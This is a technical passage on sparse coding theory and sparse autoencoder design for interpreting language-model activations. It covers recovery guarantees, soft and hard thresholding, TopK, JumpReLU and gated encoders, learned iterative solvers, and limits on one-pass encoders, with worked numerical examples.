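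A worst-case guarantee has to cover activations in which the overlaps between atoms all have the same sign, even if such activations are rare, while an average-case guarantee can ignore them. Suppose all 40 active coefficients are 1. An inactive atom's inner product with the activation is then the sum of its overlaps with the 40 active atoms. Even in a dictionary that meets the Welch bound, these overlaps could all have the same sign and add up to 1.3, more than the 1 that an active atom contributes to its own inner product. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about 0.21.

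Donoho and Tanner measured how much of the gap comes from requiring recovery of every code, by comparing that guarantee with one for almost every code on the same random dictionaries. With 2d atoms in d dimensions, basis pursuit recovers almost every code with up to 0.385d active atoms, but every code only up to 0.089d. In the experiment with 100 dimensions, those limits would be 38 and 9 active atoms, compared with 1 from coherence. The first two limits are exact only for very large problems. In small ones, the success rate starts to fall before the limit is reached.

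In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran a test at close to the size in the table. They made artificial activations with 768 dimensions from 3,072 random atoms, with 60 active on average. The coherence guarantee covers at most 16 active atoms in a dictionary of that size, but the average-case condition needs only about 470 dimensions. An SAE trained on the activations learned a dictionary with an average cosine similarity of 0.983 to the true one. When Choi and colleagues kept that dictionary and optimised the code separately for each activation, the codes had a correlation of 0.975 with the true ones, close to the recovery that the average-case condition predicts.

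### Where trained dictionaries differ from random ones

The average-case theorems assume that the atoms point in unrelated directions and that the set of active atoms doesn't depend on how the atoms overlap. Both assumptions are doubtful for an SAE trained on a language model.

Suppose a dictionary has one atom for "blue", another at right angles to it for "circle", and a third for "blue circle" that points along their sum. These three atoms are linearly dependent, so the spark is 3, and the uniqueness theorem covers only codes with one active atom, in any number of dimensions. An activation with "blue" and "circle" both at 1 can also be coded as √2 on "blue circle" alone. That code has fewer active atoms and a smaller sum of absolute values, so sparse inference will return it even if the model wrote the two variables separately. A random dictionary contains such a triple with probability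 zero, but sparse training favours them, as shown by SAEs' tendency to absorb a general feature into more specific ones.

A dependent triple can make the code ambiguous only for activations in which those atoms could take part. A dictionary could therefore fail the RIP badly and still give unique codes on nearly all real inputs. For this reason, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a weaker form of the RIP that covers only the combinations of atoms that occur in the data. Researchers can measure this weaker property on a trained SAE.

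The assumption about which atoms are active matters just as much. If related variables have similar directions and tend to occur in the same text, the overlaps between active atoms will be mostly positive and add up instead of cancelling. An average-case theorem allows recovery to fail on a small fraction of supports. With 10⁹⁶ possible supports, that fraction is still an enormous number, and a language model's inputs could fall mainly within it.

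Some departures from the random model seem harmless. Choi and colleagues also made some atoms far more common than others, as concepts are in real text, and used up to 12,288 atoms. A method that optimises each code separately, both during and after training, still recovered the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings. But they chose each active atom independently of the others, so their test doesn't cover the case that matters most for a language model, in which similar atoms tend to be active together. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, a solver that had the true dictionary recovered the codes almost perfectly even for combinations of atoms that never occurred in the training data.

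In many SAEs the researcher sets k in advance, so a k of 40 doesn't measure how many variables the model has active at once. If a model with 768 dimensions had 300 active, it would be well past the threshold of about 180, and basis pursuit would probably fail even with random atoms and the right dictionary. A code with 40 active atoms would then be an approximation, and its sparsity would be no evidence that it was the right code.

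### What non-negative codes change

The theorems so far allow negative coefficients, but SAEs with a ReLU don't produce any, which removes some ambiguities. Two different non-negative k-sparse codes can give the same activation only if some combination of atoms adds up to zero with at most k positive coefficients and at most k negative ones. For the three atoms at 120 degrees, the only combination that adds up to zero, up to scale, is the sum of all three. Its three coefficients have the same sign, so non-negative codes with at most two active atoms are unique for that dictionary. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with red, green and blue as the three atoms. Each colour mixed from at most two of them has its own point in the plane, but a salmon that contains all three shares a point with a dark red.

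The restriction doesn't help in the example with (0.8, 0.6). The third atom lies between the other two, so the combination of atoms that adds up to zero has two positive coefficients and one negative, and both codes for (1, 1) are non-negative. A "blue circle" atom between "blue" and "circle" creates the same kind of tie.

Donoho and Tanner calculated how much non-negativity helps for random dictionaries. With twice as many atoms as dimensions, it raises the limit on active atoms from 0.385d to 0.558d for almost every code, and from 0.089d to 0.134d for every code. The advantage shrinks as the number of atoms per dimension grows. For 40 active atoms out of 4,096, the method of Amelunxen and colleagues gives a threshold of about 210 dimensions, down from 246 without non-negativity.

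Because SAE coefficients are non-negative, a variable that can point either way along one direction needs two atoms, one for each sign. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* cites work that found many such nearly opposite pairs in trained SAEs. These pairs push the coherence close to 1, where the Donoho–Elad bound guarantees nothing. Exactly opposite atoms don't harm recovery, though, because basis pursuit never uses both. Lowering their coefficients by the same amount leaves the activation unchanged and reduces the sum that basis pursuit minimizes. One can therefore merge each exactly opposite pair into a single atom with a signed coefficient and compute the coherence of the smaller dictionary. Pairs that are only roughly opposite can't be merged exactly, which is one reason the paper allows negative coefficients in its own design.

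### Noise and approximate sparsity

Real activations are not exact sums of a few atoms. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, replaced uniqueness with a limit on how far apart two sparse codes can be. Suppose a k-sparse code z reproduces the activation to within a distance ε, and k satisfies the Donoho–Elad bound. Then the sparsest code ẑ that fits equally well obeys

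‖ẑ − z‖² ≤ 4ε² / (1 − μ(2k − 1))

The proof resembles the one for spark. The two reconstructions are each within ε of x, so they are within 2ε of each other. The difference between the codes has at most 2k nonzero entries, and low coherence prevents the dictionary from shrinking such a vector too much. If several codes tie for sparsest, the limit holds for all of them. Basis pursuit with an error tolerance has a similar guarantee, with 4k in place of 2k, so it covers only about half as many active atoms.

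The theorem doesn't require the error to be random noise. If an activation has ten large coefficients and a thousand tiny ones, we can take z to be the ten large ones and count the rest as error. The bound then limits how wrong the large coefficients can be but gives no information about the tiny ones.

At the error levels of SAEs, however, the bound is too loose to be useful. With ten active atoms and the lowest coherence that the Welch bound allows for d = 768 and n = 4,096, the code error can be up to 3.2ε. If an SAE leaves 10% of an activation's squared length unexplained, ε is 0.32 times the activation's length, so the error bound is about as large as the code itself. Lowering the error bound to a tenth of the activation's length would require an SAE that leaves only about 0.1% unexplained. A dictionary with the RIP at δ = 0.41 would lower the factor only from 3.2 to 2.6. If a coefficient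 is smaller than the error bound, the theorem doesn't guarantee that its atom belongs in the code.

Typical errors can be far smaller than this. If the error were random and spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, and the solver had found the right 40 atoms, only about 23% of the error's length would affect the coefficients. But an SAE's reconstruction error may include variables that have no atom in its dictionary. Their directions can overlap with existing atoms, and sparse inference will then assign part of their strength to the wrong features.

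## Soft and hard thresholding

Computing a code means deciding whether each atom is active and, if so, how large its coefficient is. The way to do both with the least computation is to calculate one number u per atom, usually the atom's inner product with the activation, and apply a fixed rule that sets small values to zero. Statisticians developed two such rules, soft and hard thresholding, and the nonlinearities in today's SAEs are variants of them.

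### One coefficient at a time

When the atoms are orthogonal, a rule for one number at a time gives the optimal code, because the reconstruction error splits into a separate term (u − z)² for each atom, plus a constant. Soft thresholding follows from the penalty on absolute values. It picks the z that minimises

½(u − z)² + λ|z|

Let u be positive. Raising z from zero adds λ per unit to the penalty and takes u − z per unit off the squared-error term, so it pays until z reaches u − λ. If u is below λ, it never pays, and z stays at zero. Negative values work the same way with the signs reversed, which gives

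z = sign(u) · max(|u| − λ, 0)

Hard thresholding follows from adding the same penalty λ for any nonzero z. The best nonzero choice is z = u, which leaves no error and gives a total loss of λ, while z = 0 gives a loss of ½u². The rule therefore keeps u unchanged when |u| is above √(2λ) and returns zero otherwise.

To compare the rules, set both cutoffs to 1, which takes λ = 1 for the soft rule and λ = ½ for the hard one:

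| u | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

The soft rule shrinks every value it keeps by the same amount, so the largest value loses a fifth of its size and 1.2 loses five sixths. The hard rule doesn't change the values it keeps, but changing u by 0.02 can change its output by 1.01.

Fan and Li (2001), in *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and Its Oracle Properties*, argued that a thresholding rule should set small coefficients to zero, leave large ones nearly unbiased, and change continuously with the data. Neither standard rule meets all three requirements, because soft thresholding biases large coefficients and hard thresholding is discontinuous. Fan and Li's rule, SCAD, subtracts λ from values just above the cutoff, progressively less from larger values, and nothing from values above about 3.7λ.

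How much the bias and the jump matter depends on the noise. In *Ideal Spatial Adaptation by Wavelet Shrinkage*, Donoho and Johnstone (1994) considered n coefficients, each observed with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. They set the cutoff at σ√(2 ln n). When n is large, n values of pure noise very probably all stay below this cutoff. They proved that the expected squared error of soft thresholding is at most about 2 ln n + 1 times that of an oracle that knows which coefficients are worth keeping. For n = 4,096, the cutoff is 4.08σ and the factor is 17.6.

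A very large coefficient nearly reaches that factor. Its soft estimate has an expected squared error of 17.6σ², of which 16.6σ² comes from bias, while the hard estimate's error is only the noise variance, σ². Near the cutoff, however, the hard estimate has the higher variance. If the true coefficient is exactly 4.08σ, the hard rule deletes it half the time and keeps it unshrunk the other half, so the variance is about 6.1σ², compared with 0.34σ² for the soft rule.

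Shrinkage can be useful. Donoho (1995) proved in *De-Noising by Soft-Thresholding* that soft thresholding very probably returns a function at least as smooth as the true one. The cutoff exceeds nearly all the noise, so subtracting it makes a coefficient unlikely to exceed its true value. Shrinkage may therefore suit an engineer who wants to avoid spurious ripples in a signal better than someone who wants to know how strongly a feature was active.

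### From the rules to the encoder

When atoms overlap, one pass of thresholding is no longer enough in general. A standard method starts from z = 0 and repeats

z ← threshold( z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz) )

where η is a step size. Each pass works out what the current code fails to reconstruct, adds each atom's inner product with that remainder to its coefficient, and thresholds the result. With η = 1, the first pass returns threshold(Dᵀx). As Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) point out in *AbsTopK*, an SAE encoder is this first pass with a learned matrix W in place of Dᵀ and a learned offset.

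If coefficients cannot be negative, different penalties lead to different encoders. The L1 penalty, which is the sum of absolute values, leads to a ReLU. A fixed penalty for each active atom leads to JumpReLU, which passes u unchanged above a threshold θ and returns zero below it. A limit of k active atoms leads to TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

The shrinkage comes from training with an L1 penalty, not from the ReLU itself. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) shows this with a single variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the SAE outputs a when the variable is 1, the expected loss is p((1 − a)² + λa), which is lowest at a = 1 − λ/2 however rare the variable is. (The amount subtracted is λ/2 instead of λ because the loss has no factor of ½.) For a variable of strength g, the SAE outputs g − λ/2, or 0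 if g is less than λ/2.

### Measuring the shrinkage

Wright and Sharkey trained SAEs on all six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model. On five layers, the reconstructions averaged only 84% to 89% of the length of the activations. Shrinkage accounts for only part of this gap, because an imperfect reconstruction is shorter than the activation even when it has no bias, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. For example, a reconstruction that leaves 10% of the activation's squared length unexplained has about 95% of its length. They therefore measured bias by finding the single factor that best rescales all of an SAE's reconstructions. By this measure, the output of ReLU SAEs on a one-layer model was still too small, and the bias grew with λ.

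Wright and Sharkey tried to repair this by freezing the encoder, so that the support couldn't change, and training one multiplier per feature without the penalty. Reconstruction error fell by 6%. Replacing the real activations with reconstructions makes the language model worse at predicting text, and the multipliers reduced that damage by 16%. Training the dictionary along with the multipliers raised the two figures to 9% and 24%. Weak features needed the largest multipliers, as the theory predicts. Frequent features also needed large ones, which the one-variable theory doesn't explain. The correlation between the multiplier and the logarithm of the frequency was 0.79.

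Wright and Sharkey also describe shrinkage that the penalty does not cause. Interference from other atoms makes a feature's u noisy, and regression on a noisy input gives too small a coefficient, an effect statisticians call regression dilution. They attribute this shrinkage to the encoder, so they did not expect their repair to remove it.

### Separating support from size

Later designs separate choosing the active atoms from estimating their coefficients. The gated encoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues computes two numbers for each atom along the same direction, with different scales and offsets. The first determines whether the atom is active, and the second gives its coefficient. The L1 penalty applies only to the first, and the reconstructions showed no shrinkage. At many of the sites tested in models of up to seven billion parameters, gated SAEs needed about half as many active features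 as ReLU SAEs to preserve the model's predictions equally well.

Most of the gated SAE's gain over the ReLU SAE did not come from removing shrinkage. When the same team froze a trained ReLU SAE's directions and corrected only the sizes of its activations, the shrinkage went away but most of the gap to the gated SAE remained. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found a similar result when comparing ReLU and TopK SAEs in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They kept the same active features in each code and refitted the coefficients to minimise the error. Refitting raised the coefficients of ReLU SAEs on average but did not systematically raise those of TopK SAEs, and it closed only part of the gap between the two.

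I think the most likely explanation is the one Rajamanoharan and colleagues give, that the L1 penalty also leads training to worse directions. A result in Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* fits this. The team took dictionaries from ReLU SAEs trained with different penalties, discarded the encoders, and computed the codes with a stronger solver. The best dictionary came from an SAE with 99 active features on average, even when the solver was limited to far fewer. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concede, though, that deleting the many faint activations of a ReLU SAE after training might close part of the gap with the gated design.

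JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold θ and adds a fixed penalty λ to the loss for each active feature. Ordinary gradient training can't adjust θ, because a tiny change in it almost never switches a feature on or off for a given input, so the loss on that input doesn't change. The average loss over many inputs does depend on θ, and *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) estimates its slope from inputs whose u falls in a narrow window around θ. The threshold settles where switching the feature on for these borderline inputs reduces reconstruction error by λ on average. For an isolated atom, this is the hard-thresholding rule.

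On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs with 131,000 features reconstructed activations better than gated SAEs at equal sparsity, and as well as TopK SAEs or slightly better. Five people judged 405 features without knowing which design each came from, and found features from the three designs about equally interpretable. However, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more features active on over a tenth of tokens (the words and word pieces a model reads) than gated SAEs did, and such features tend to be harder to interpret.

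TopK has since become the usual choice, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* calls it the most popular. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses it to avoid the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. But TopK gives every input k active atoms, however many variables the input contains, which Gao and colleagues themselves think is probably suboptimal. Some researchers combine the designs. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes an SAE trained on GPT-4o with k = 64 and then run with one JumpReLU threshold for all features. On average, 64 features passed the threshold, and each feature's activity no longer depended on the others.

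### Iterative hard thresholding

TopK came into autoencoders from compressed sensing. Iterative hard thresholding repeats the update given earlier and keeps only the k largest entries at each pass. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) starts from a variant that also refits the coefficients. Each pass takes the positions of the k largest entries of z + Dᵀ(x − Dz) as the support, then finds the least-squares coefficients on that support.

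Suppose the first two atoms are orthogonal, and the third has an inner product of 0.5 with the first and 0 with the second. The activation is the first atom at strength 1 plus the second at 0.3. Its inner products with the three atoms are then 1, 0.3 and 0.5, so with k = 2 the first pass wrongly selects the first and third. The refit gives them coefficients of 1 and 0, because the third atom doesn't improve the fit once the first is included. The residual is 0.3 times the second atom. On the next pass the three entries are 1, 0.3 and 0, so the method correctly selects the first and second atoms.

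Makhzani and Frey's autoencoder keeps only the first selection. They proved that this is enough when the atoms overlap little and the active coefficients don't differ too much in size. Instead of refitting exactly, they let ordinary training adjust the encoder and the dictionary together, on the selected atoms only. They wanted to classify images of digits and toys, for which speed mattered more than exact codes. A TopK SAE also selects only once and skips the exact refit. In the example, with W equal to Dᵀ, it would select the third feature, at 0.5, and miss the second. Skipping the refit probably also explains why Gao and colleagues could improve even the TopK reconstructions by refitting.

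### Negative coefficients

Hard thresholding in its original form keeps large negative values as well as large positive ones. Zhu and colleagues restore this property in AbsTopK, which keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. A variable that can be positive or negative then needs one atom instead of two. In one of their SAEs, a single feature was positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

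In tests on four language models, AbsTopK gave lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU at most sparsity levels. Its advantage in steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a feature's direction to its activations, was modest. At one layer of Qwen3-4B, steering raised a safety score from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK and to 78.2 with TopK. A simple direction computed from labelled examples reached 80.6 there, and it beat AbsTopK on the same score in the other three settings. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* also uses AbsTopK, as part of a design meant to make separate training runs agree.

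Non-negative codes can also be unique where codes that allow negative coefficients are not. When the first two of the three atoms at 120 degrees are active at equal strength, TopK with k = 2 selects the right pair. AbsTopK selects the third atom first, because its inner product is the largest in absolute value, and with k = 1 it reconstructs the activation perfectly from the one atom that was inactive. The better choice therefore depends on whether the model's variables take both signs, which can't be determined from lower reconstruction error alone.

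### Each nonlinearity as a projection

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric account of what each nonlinearity can detect. It treats each one as a projection, which replaces the vector of u values with the nearest point in an allowed set. For ReLU, the set contains every vector without negative entries, and for TopK, it contains those that also have at most k nonzero entries. JumpReLU combines a ReLU with a second projection that turns each entry into 0 or 1.

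The projection determines which inputs can activate a feature. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a feature is active when one weighted sum of the activation's entries passes a cutoff, so it is active for every input on one side of a flat boundary. Such a feature can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else. With TopK, a feature is active only when its value is among the k largest, so the region where it is active is a union of pyramids whose shape depends on the other features. TopK suits concepts that differ in direction, but because k is fixed, it also requires every concept to need the same number of atoms.

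Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. They scored features by F1, which is 1 when a feature is active on all of a concept's inputs and no others. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on a cluster closer to the origin that no line could separate. In another test, five clusters filled subspaces of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained more than 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, while ReLU and JumpReLU used more atoms for the larger clusters. In small transformers that the team trained on an artificial grammar, TopK also needed a different k for each part of speech.

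In the cluster experiments each input belongs to exactly one concept, while in the sparse linear model an activation is a sum of several variables. The failures therefore show what happens when the sparse linear model is wrong in particular ways, not that a language model's variables look like these clusters. They are still a reason to expect SAEs that differ only in their nonlinearity to learn different features, even at similar reconstruction error.

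### What a better threshold can mend

Errors in the size of activations are the easiest to fix. If the support (the set of active features) is right, refitting the activations removes the shrinkage. TopK and JumpReLU mostly avoid shrinkage from the start.

A separate cutoff also helps with false activations, as long as they are weaker than the real ones. An inactive variable often has a small positive u because of interference. A ReLU can suppress it only by lowering the offset, which lowers every true activation by the same amount. JumpReLU can remove it without changing the large values. Gao and colleagues found some evidence that this works in practice. They described each feature by simple word patterns, and the share of activations these patterns accounted for was over 1.5 times as large in TopK SAEs as in ReLU SAEs, with only slightly more false predictions.

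However, no cutoff can change the order of the u values. In the example with inner products 1, 0.3 and 0.5, any single cutoff that keeps the second atom also keeps the third. Separate thresholds for each atom could select the right atoms for this input, but they would then miss the third variable whenever it really was active at 0.5. A refit on the wrong support would set the third coefficient to zero, but it couldn't restore the second atom. With other atoms, even the reconstruction error doesn't reveal the wrong support, as with the earlier activation (1, 1), which two different pairs of atoms reproduce exactly.

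These errors are probably most common among weak activations. Google DeepMind's team kept one SAE's dictionary fixed and compared its encoder with the stronger solver. For the feature they plotted, the two methods agreed well when the feature was strongly active, but their low values were barely correlated. The team couldn't tell whether the low values were noise or weak signals that the two methods detect differently. So a claim that a feature was weakly active on a sentence deserves much less trust than a claim that it was strongly active.

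Other errors are in the dictionary. When a specific feature absorbs a general one, the general one fails to activate where it should, and *A is for Absorption* traces this to the pressure for sparsity. Replacing the L1 penalty with a count of active atoms keeps that pressure, because the "blue circle" code has a lower penalty under either measure. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that when an SAE has fewer atoms than there are true variables, and those variables are correlated, it mixes parts of one variable into the atom for another. The reconstruction loss, which all these designs share, causes this, and a new threshold only changes when the mixed atom is active.

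## What an encoder can recover in one pass

An SAE encoder scores every atom once and then applies a threshold. No threshold can change the order of the scores, but training can, because it adjusts the matrix W that produces them. Some limits on what W can do follow from simple linear algebra, and others from research on fast approximations to sparse coding, most of which predates the use of SAEs on language models.

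### Four atoms in three dimensions

Suppose the dictionary has these atoms:

D₁ = (1, 0, 0), D₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0), D₃ = (0, 0, 1), D₄ = (0, 0.6, 0.8)

The activation x = (2, 0, 1) is 2D₁ + D₃. It has no other non-negative code, because D₂ and D₄ both have a positive middle entry and the middle entry of x is zero. Any error on this input therefore comes from the encoder.

The first pass of iterative thresholding, starting from z = 0 with a step size of 1, takes the inner product of x with each atom. The scores are 2, 1.6, 1 and 0.8, so keeping the top two selects D₁ and D₂. D₂ is inactive, but it scores 1.6 because it has an overlap of 0.8 with D₁, which is active at strength 2. Methods that take several steps can avoid this mistake. Matching pursuit, for example, picks D₁, subtracts its contribution from x, and then correctly picks D₃.

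An SAE takes only one step, but the rows of W need not be the atoms. For D₂ it could use the row (0, 1.67, 0), which gives a score of 1 when D₂ is active at strength 1 and 0 for any amount of D₁ or D₃. On x, the score for D₂ falls from 1.6 to 0, and the two highest scores now belong to the right atoms. But the row also gives a score of 1 when D₄ is active at strength 1. Using D₂ itself as the row would give only 0.36, the overlap between D₂ and D₄, so the new row nearly triples the interference from D₄.

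Some interference is unavoidable in this dictionary, because D₂ = 0.8D₁ − 0.8D₃ + D₄. If a row w scores 1 on D₂, then

0.8(w·D₁) − 0.8(w·D₃) + w·D₄ = 1

so its scores on the other three atoms can't all be zero. The best compromise makes all three the same size, 1/2.6 or about 0.385, and the row that does this is (0.385, 1.154, −0.385). Choosing every row this way gives the scores in the last column:

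| Activation | Active atoms | Scores with the atoms as rows | Scores with the compromise rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) | D₁ at 2, D₃ at 1 | 2, 1.6, 1, 0.8 | 2.29, 0.38, 1.57, −0.38 |
| (2, 0.6, 0.8) | D₁ at 2, D₄ at 1 | 2, 1.96, 0.8, 1 | 1.71, 1.15, 0.86, 0.23 |

The compromise rows select the right atoms for the first activation but give them the wrong strengths. For the second activation, they still select D₂ instead of D₄.

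The best row also depends on the data. Suppose we predict the coefficient of D₂ from x by linear regression. If all four atoms are equally common and independent, regression gives, up to scale, the row (0.35, 1.20, −0.35), which is close to the compromise. If D₄ never occurs in the data, regression gives exactly (0, 1.67, 0). An SAE's training loss isn't the regression loss, but it should push the rows the same way, towards removing interference from atoms that are often active and allowing it from rare ones.

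An SAE feature therefore has two directions. Its atom is what it adds to the reconstruction, and its encoder row determines when it is active. On text where D₄ is rare, a feature with the row (0, 1.67, 0) would seem to respond only to its own atom. On new text where D₄ is common, D₄ would wrongly activate it at full strength, and you could not have predicted this from its atom or its examples from the old text.

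### Training an encoder to imitate a solver

Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, wanted sparse codes quickly enough for real-time image recognition. They wrote one pass of iterative soft thresholding as

z ← threshold( Wx + Sz )

In the standard method, W = ηDᵀ and S = I − ηDᵀD, where I is the identity matrix. S implements the competition between atoms, as inhibition does in the LCA. Gregor and LeCun fixed the number of passes and trained W, S and the thresholds to reproduce the codes from a slow solver. They called the result the learned iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (LISTA).

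The first pass, where z is still zero, is again the SAE encoder, threshold(Wx). Gregor and LeCun also trained it on its own, as a baseline. The table gives the squared distance from the solver's codes on image patches of 10 by 10 pixels:

| Encoder | 100 atoms | 400 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, untrained | 21 | 22 |
| One pass, trained | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| Trained, with 1 further pass | 1.50 | 2.45 |
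| Trained, with 3 further passes | 0.98 | 2.12 |
| Trained, with 7 further passes | 0.52 | 1.62 |

Training W removes most of the error, although this comparison disadvantages the untrained method because its first step is small. Adding a single pass of competition roughly halves the remaining error. A faster-converging version of the untrained method needed 18 passes to match that result with 100 atoms and 35 with 400.

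How much the remaining error matters depends on how the codes are used. When Gregor and LeCun classified handwritten digits from the codes, the error rate was 2.65% with the one-pass encoder and 2.15% with exact codes. A classifier can average over many slightly wrong coefficients, which isn't possible when someone draws a conclusion about the model from a single SAE feature.

### What the best encoder rows look like

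LISTA learns its matrices W and S through training, which doesn't explain why they work. In *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) let each pass have its own matrices. They proved that if the passes are to converge to the true code for every code with at most k active atoms, S must approach I − WD and the thresholds must approach zero as the passes go on.

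The reason is easy to see at the end point. Once z is correct, x equals Dz, and a further pass must leave z alone. So WDz + Sz must equal z for every sparse z, which requires S = I − WD. Substituting this into the formula gives

z ← threshold( z + W(x − Dz) )

This ties S to W, a condition called weight coupling, but W doesn't have to be a multiple of Dᵀ. In a simulation with 250 dimensions and 500 random atoms, about 50 of them active at a time, a coupled network with 16 passes recovered codes as accurately as the original LISTA and had fewer parameters to train.

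Chen and colleagues also identified a good choice of W. Each row should score 1 on its own atom, and its largest score on any other atom should be as small as possible. When every row is chosen this way, the largest score that any row gives another atom is what they call the generalised coherence, μ̃. The compromise rows in the four-atom example follow this rule, and they lower the worst overlap from 0.8 (the coherence) to 0.385 (the generalised coherence).

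This choice of W uses only the dictionary, so *ALISTA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) computes W before any training, by minimising the sum of the squared overlaps between rows and atoms. For D₂ in the example, this gives (0.35, 1.20, −0.35), the same row as regression on equally common, independent atoms. Training then sets only a step size and a threshold for each pass. ALISTA still matches the accuracy of LISTA, as *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) notes.

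Liu and colleagues proved that their method recovers every code with k active atoms if k < (1 + 1/μ̃)/2. This is the Donoho–Elad bound with μ̃ in place of μ, so a separate encoder can help when a few pairs of atoms overlap badly. The benefit is limited because a version of the Welch bound, cited by Ivanitskiy and colleagues, holds even when the encoder differs from the dictionary. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the lower bound on μ̃ is therefore 0.033, the same as for μ.

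The proof also shows what a single pass can recover. To keep inactive atoms at zero, the first threshold must exceed the worst possible interference. With ten active atoms, μ̃ at its lower bound and strengths of at most 1, that threshold is about 0.33. Interference can also lower an active atom's score by up to 0.29, so the first pass may miss any active atom with a strength below about 0.62. The worst possible interference falls with each later pass, so the threshold can fall too, and the error bound is multiplied by 0.62 each time. After ten passes, the bound is below 1% of its starting value. An SAE makes only the first pass, where the threshold is highest.

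These are worst-case figures, and training can do better on typical data. *Algorithm Unrolling* (2019), a review of such networks, describes work by Xin and colleagues in which a learned network recovered codes even when the atoms were correlated, a case the classical iterations handle poorly. But this approach is hard to copy for language models because nobody has examples with known codes. *Hyperparameter Tuning is All You Need for LISTA* (2021) points out that ALISTA needs such examples for training because it converges to the true code and not to the minimiser of the sparse coding objective. An SAE has to learn its encoder rows from reconstruction alone, while its dictionary is still changing.

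### The amortisation-gap theorem

In a perfect one-pass encoder, each row would have an inner product of 1 with its own atom and 0 with every other. The product WD of the encoder and dictionary matrices would then be the identity matrix. Liu and colleagues note that this is impossible when there are more atoms than dimensions. O'Neill and colleagues use this fact to prove that no encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU can recover all sparse codes once two or more atoms may be active.

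Let G = WD, so that Gᵢⱼ is the score of row i when only atom j is active, at strength 1. G is an n × n matrix, but its rank, the number of independent directions in which its outputs can vary, is at most d, because those outputs are computed from an activation with d entries.

A nonlinearity can raise the rank, so the rank argument alone doesn't show that n coefficients can't be recovered from d numbers. The appendix introduces the proof with roughly that argument and says that the nonlinearity doesn't help, but the three atoms at 120 degrees in a plane are a counterexample. With the atoms themselves as encoder rows, G has 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else, and its rank is 2. The ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, which leaves the identity matrix, with rank 3. That is why this encoder could recover any code with one active atom.

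The full proof closes this gap by using inputs with two active atoms. It has three steps:

1. When only atom i is active, at strength s, output i must be s. This requires Gᵢᵢ = 1. The other outputs must be zero, which the ReLU allows as long as their scores are zero or negative.
2. When atom j is also active, at strength t, output i must still be s. Since s is positive, the ReLU passes the score unchanged, so s + Gᵢⱼt = s and Gᵢⱼ = 0.
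3. Repeating this for every pair makes G the identity matrix, with rank n. Its rank is at most d, which is less than n, so no such encoder exists.

The 120-degree encoder fails at the second step, so it returns two equally active atoms at half strength. The ReLU can zero out interference in an inactive atom, but it can't remove interference from an active one.

So the argument still holds with the nonlinearity, and it covers more than the plain ReLU. An offset adds the same amount to a row's score whichever atoms are active, so the second step still forces Gᵢⱼ to be zero. The same step applies to TopK and JumpReLU, which, like ReLU, don't change the values they keep. The argument also covers gated SAEs, which choose atoms separately from estimating their strengths, because the estimate is still linear in x.

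The theorem, however, doesn't set a minimum size for the error. A matrix of rank 768 can't equal the 4,096 × 4,096 identity matrix, but each of its entries can be within 0.033 of the identity's if the Welch bound is attainable. Whether these errors ruin a code depends on how many atoms are active, how their overlaps add up, and whether one needs the exact strengths.

### Why other theorems promise recovery

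Ivanitskiy and colleagues study almost the same encoder, with the atoms as encoder rows, an added offset and a ReLU. They assume that every active atom has strength 1 and prove only that the encoder recovers the correct support.

Their worst-case result comes with a test that, unlike checking the spark or the RIP, needs only the dictionary's table of overlaps. When at most k atoms are active, an inactive atom's score can be as high as the sum of its k largest positive overlaps. An active atom's score can be as low as 1 minus the total size of its k − 1 most negative overlaps. An offset can separate the two cases exactly when the first number is below the second for every atom.

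For the four-atom dictionary, the test allows only one active atom because D₂ has positive overlaps of 0.8 and 0.36, which add up to more than 1. For dictionaries that meet the Welch bound and have at least two more atoms than dimensions, the limit grows in proportion to √d. With d = 768 and n = 4,096, it would be 15 active atoms, the same number the coherence bound guarantees for basis pursuit. The limit for random Gaussian dictionaries is lower by a factor that grows slowly with n.

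When the active atoms are random, the interference mostly cancels. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the encoder then very probably finds the exact support for k up to the order of d/log n, provided the dictionary's overlaps are low and evenly spread. For these sizes, d/log n is about 92, but that figure leaves out a large constant. With a 1% chance of any error, their explicit formula guarantees recovery of only about 3 active atoms even at the Welch bound, fewer than the worst-case result does.

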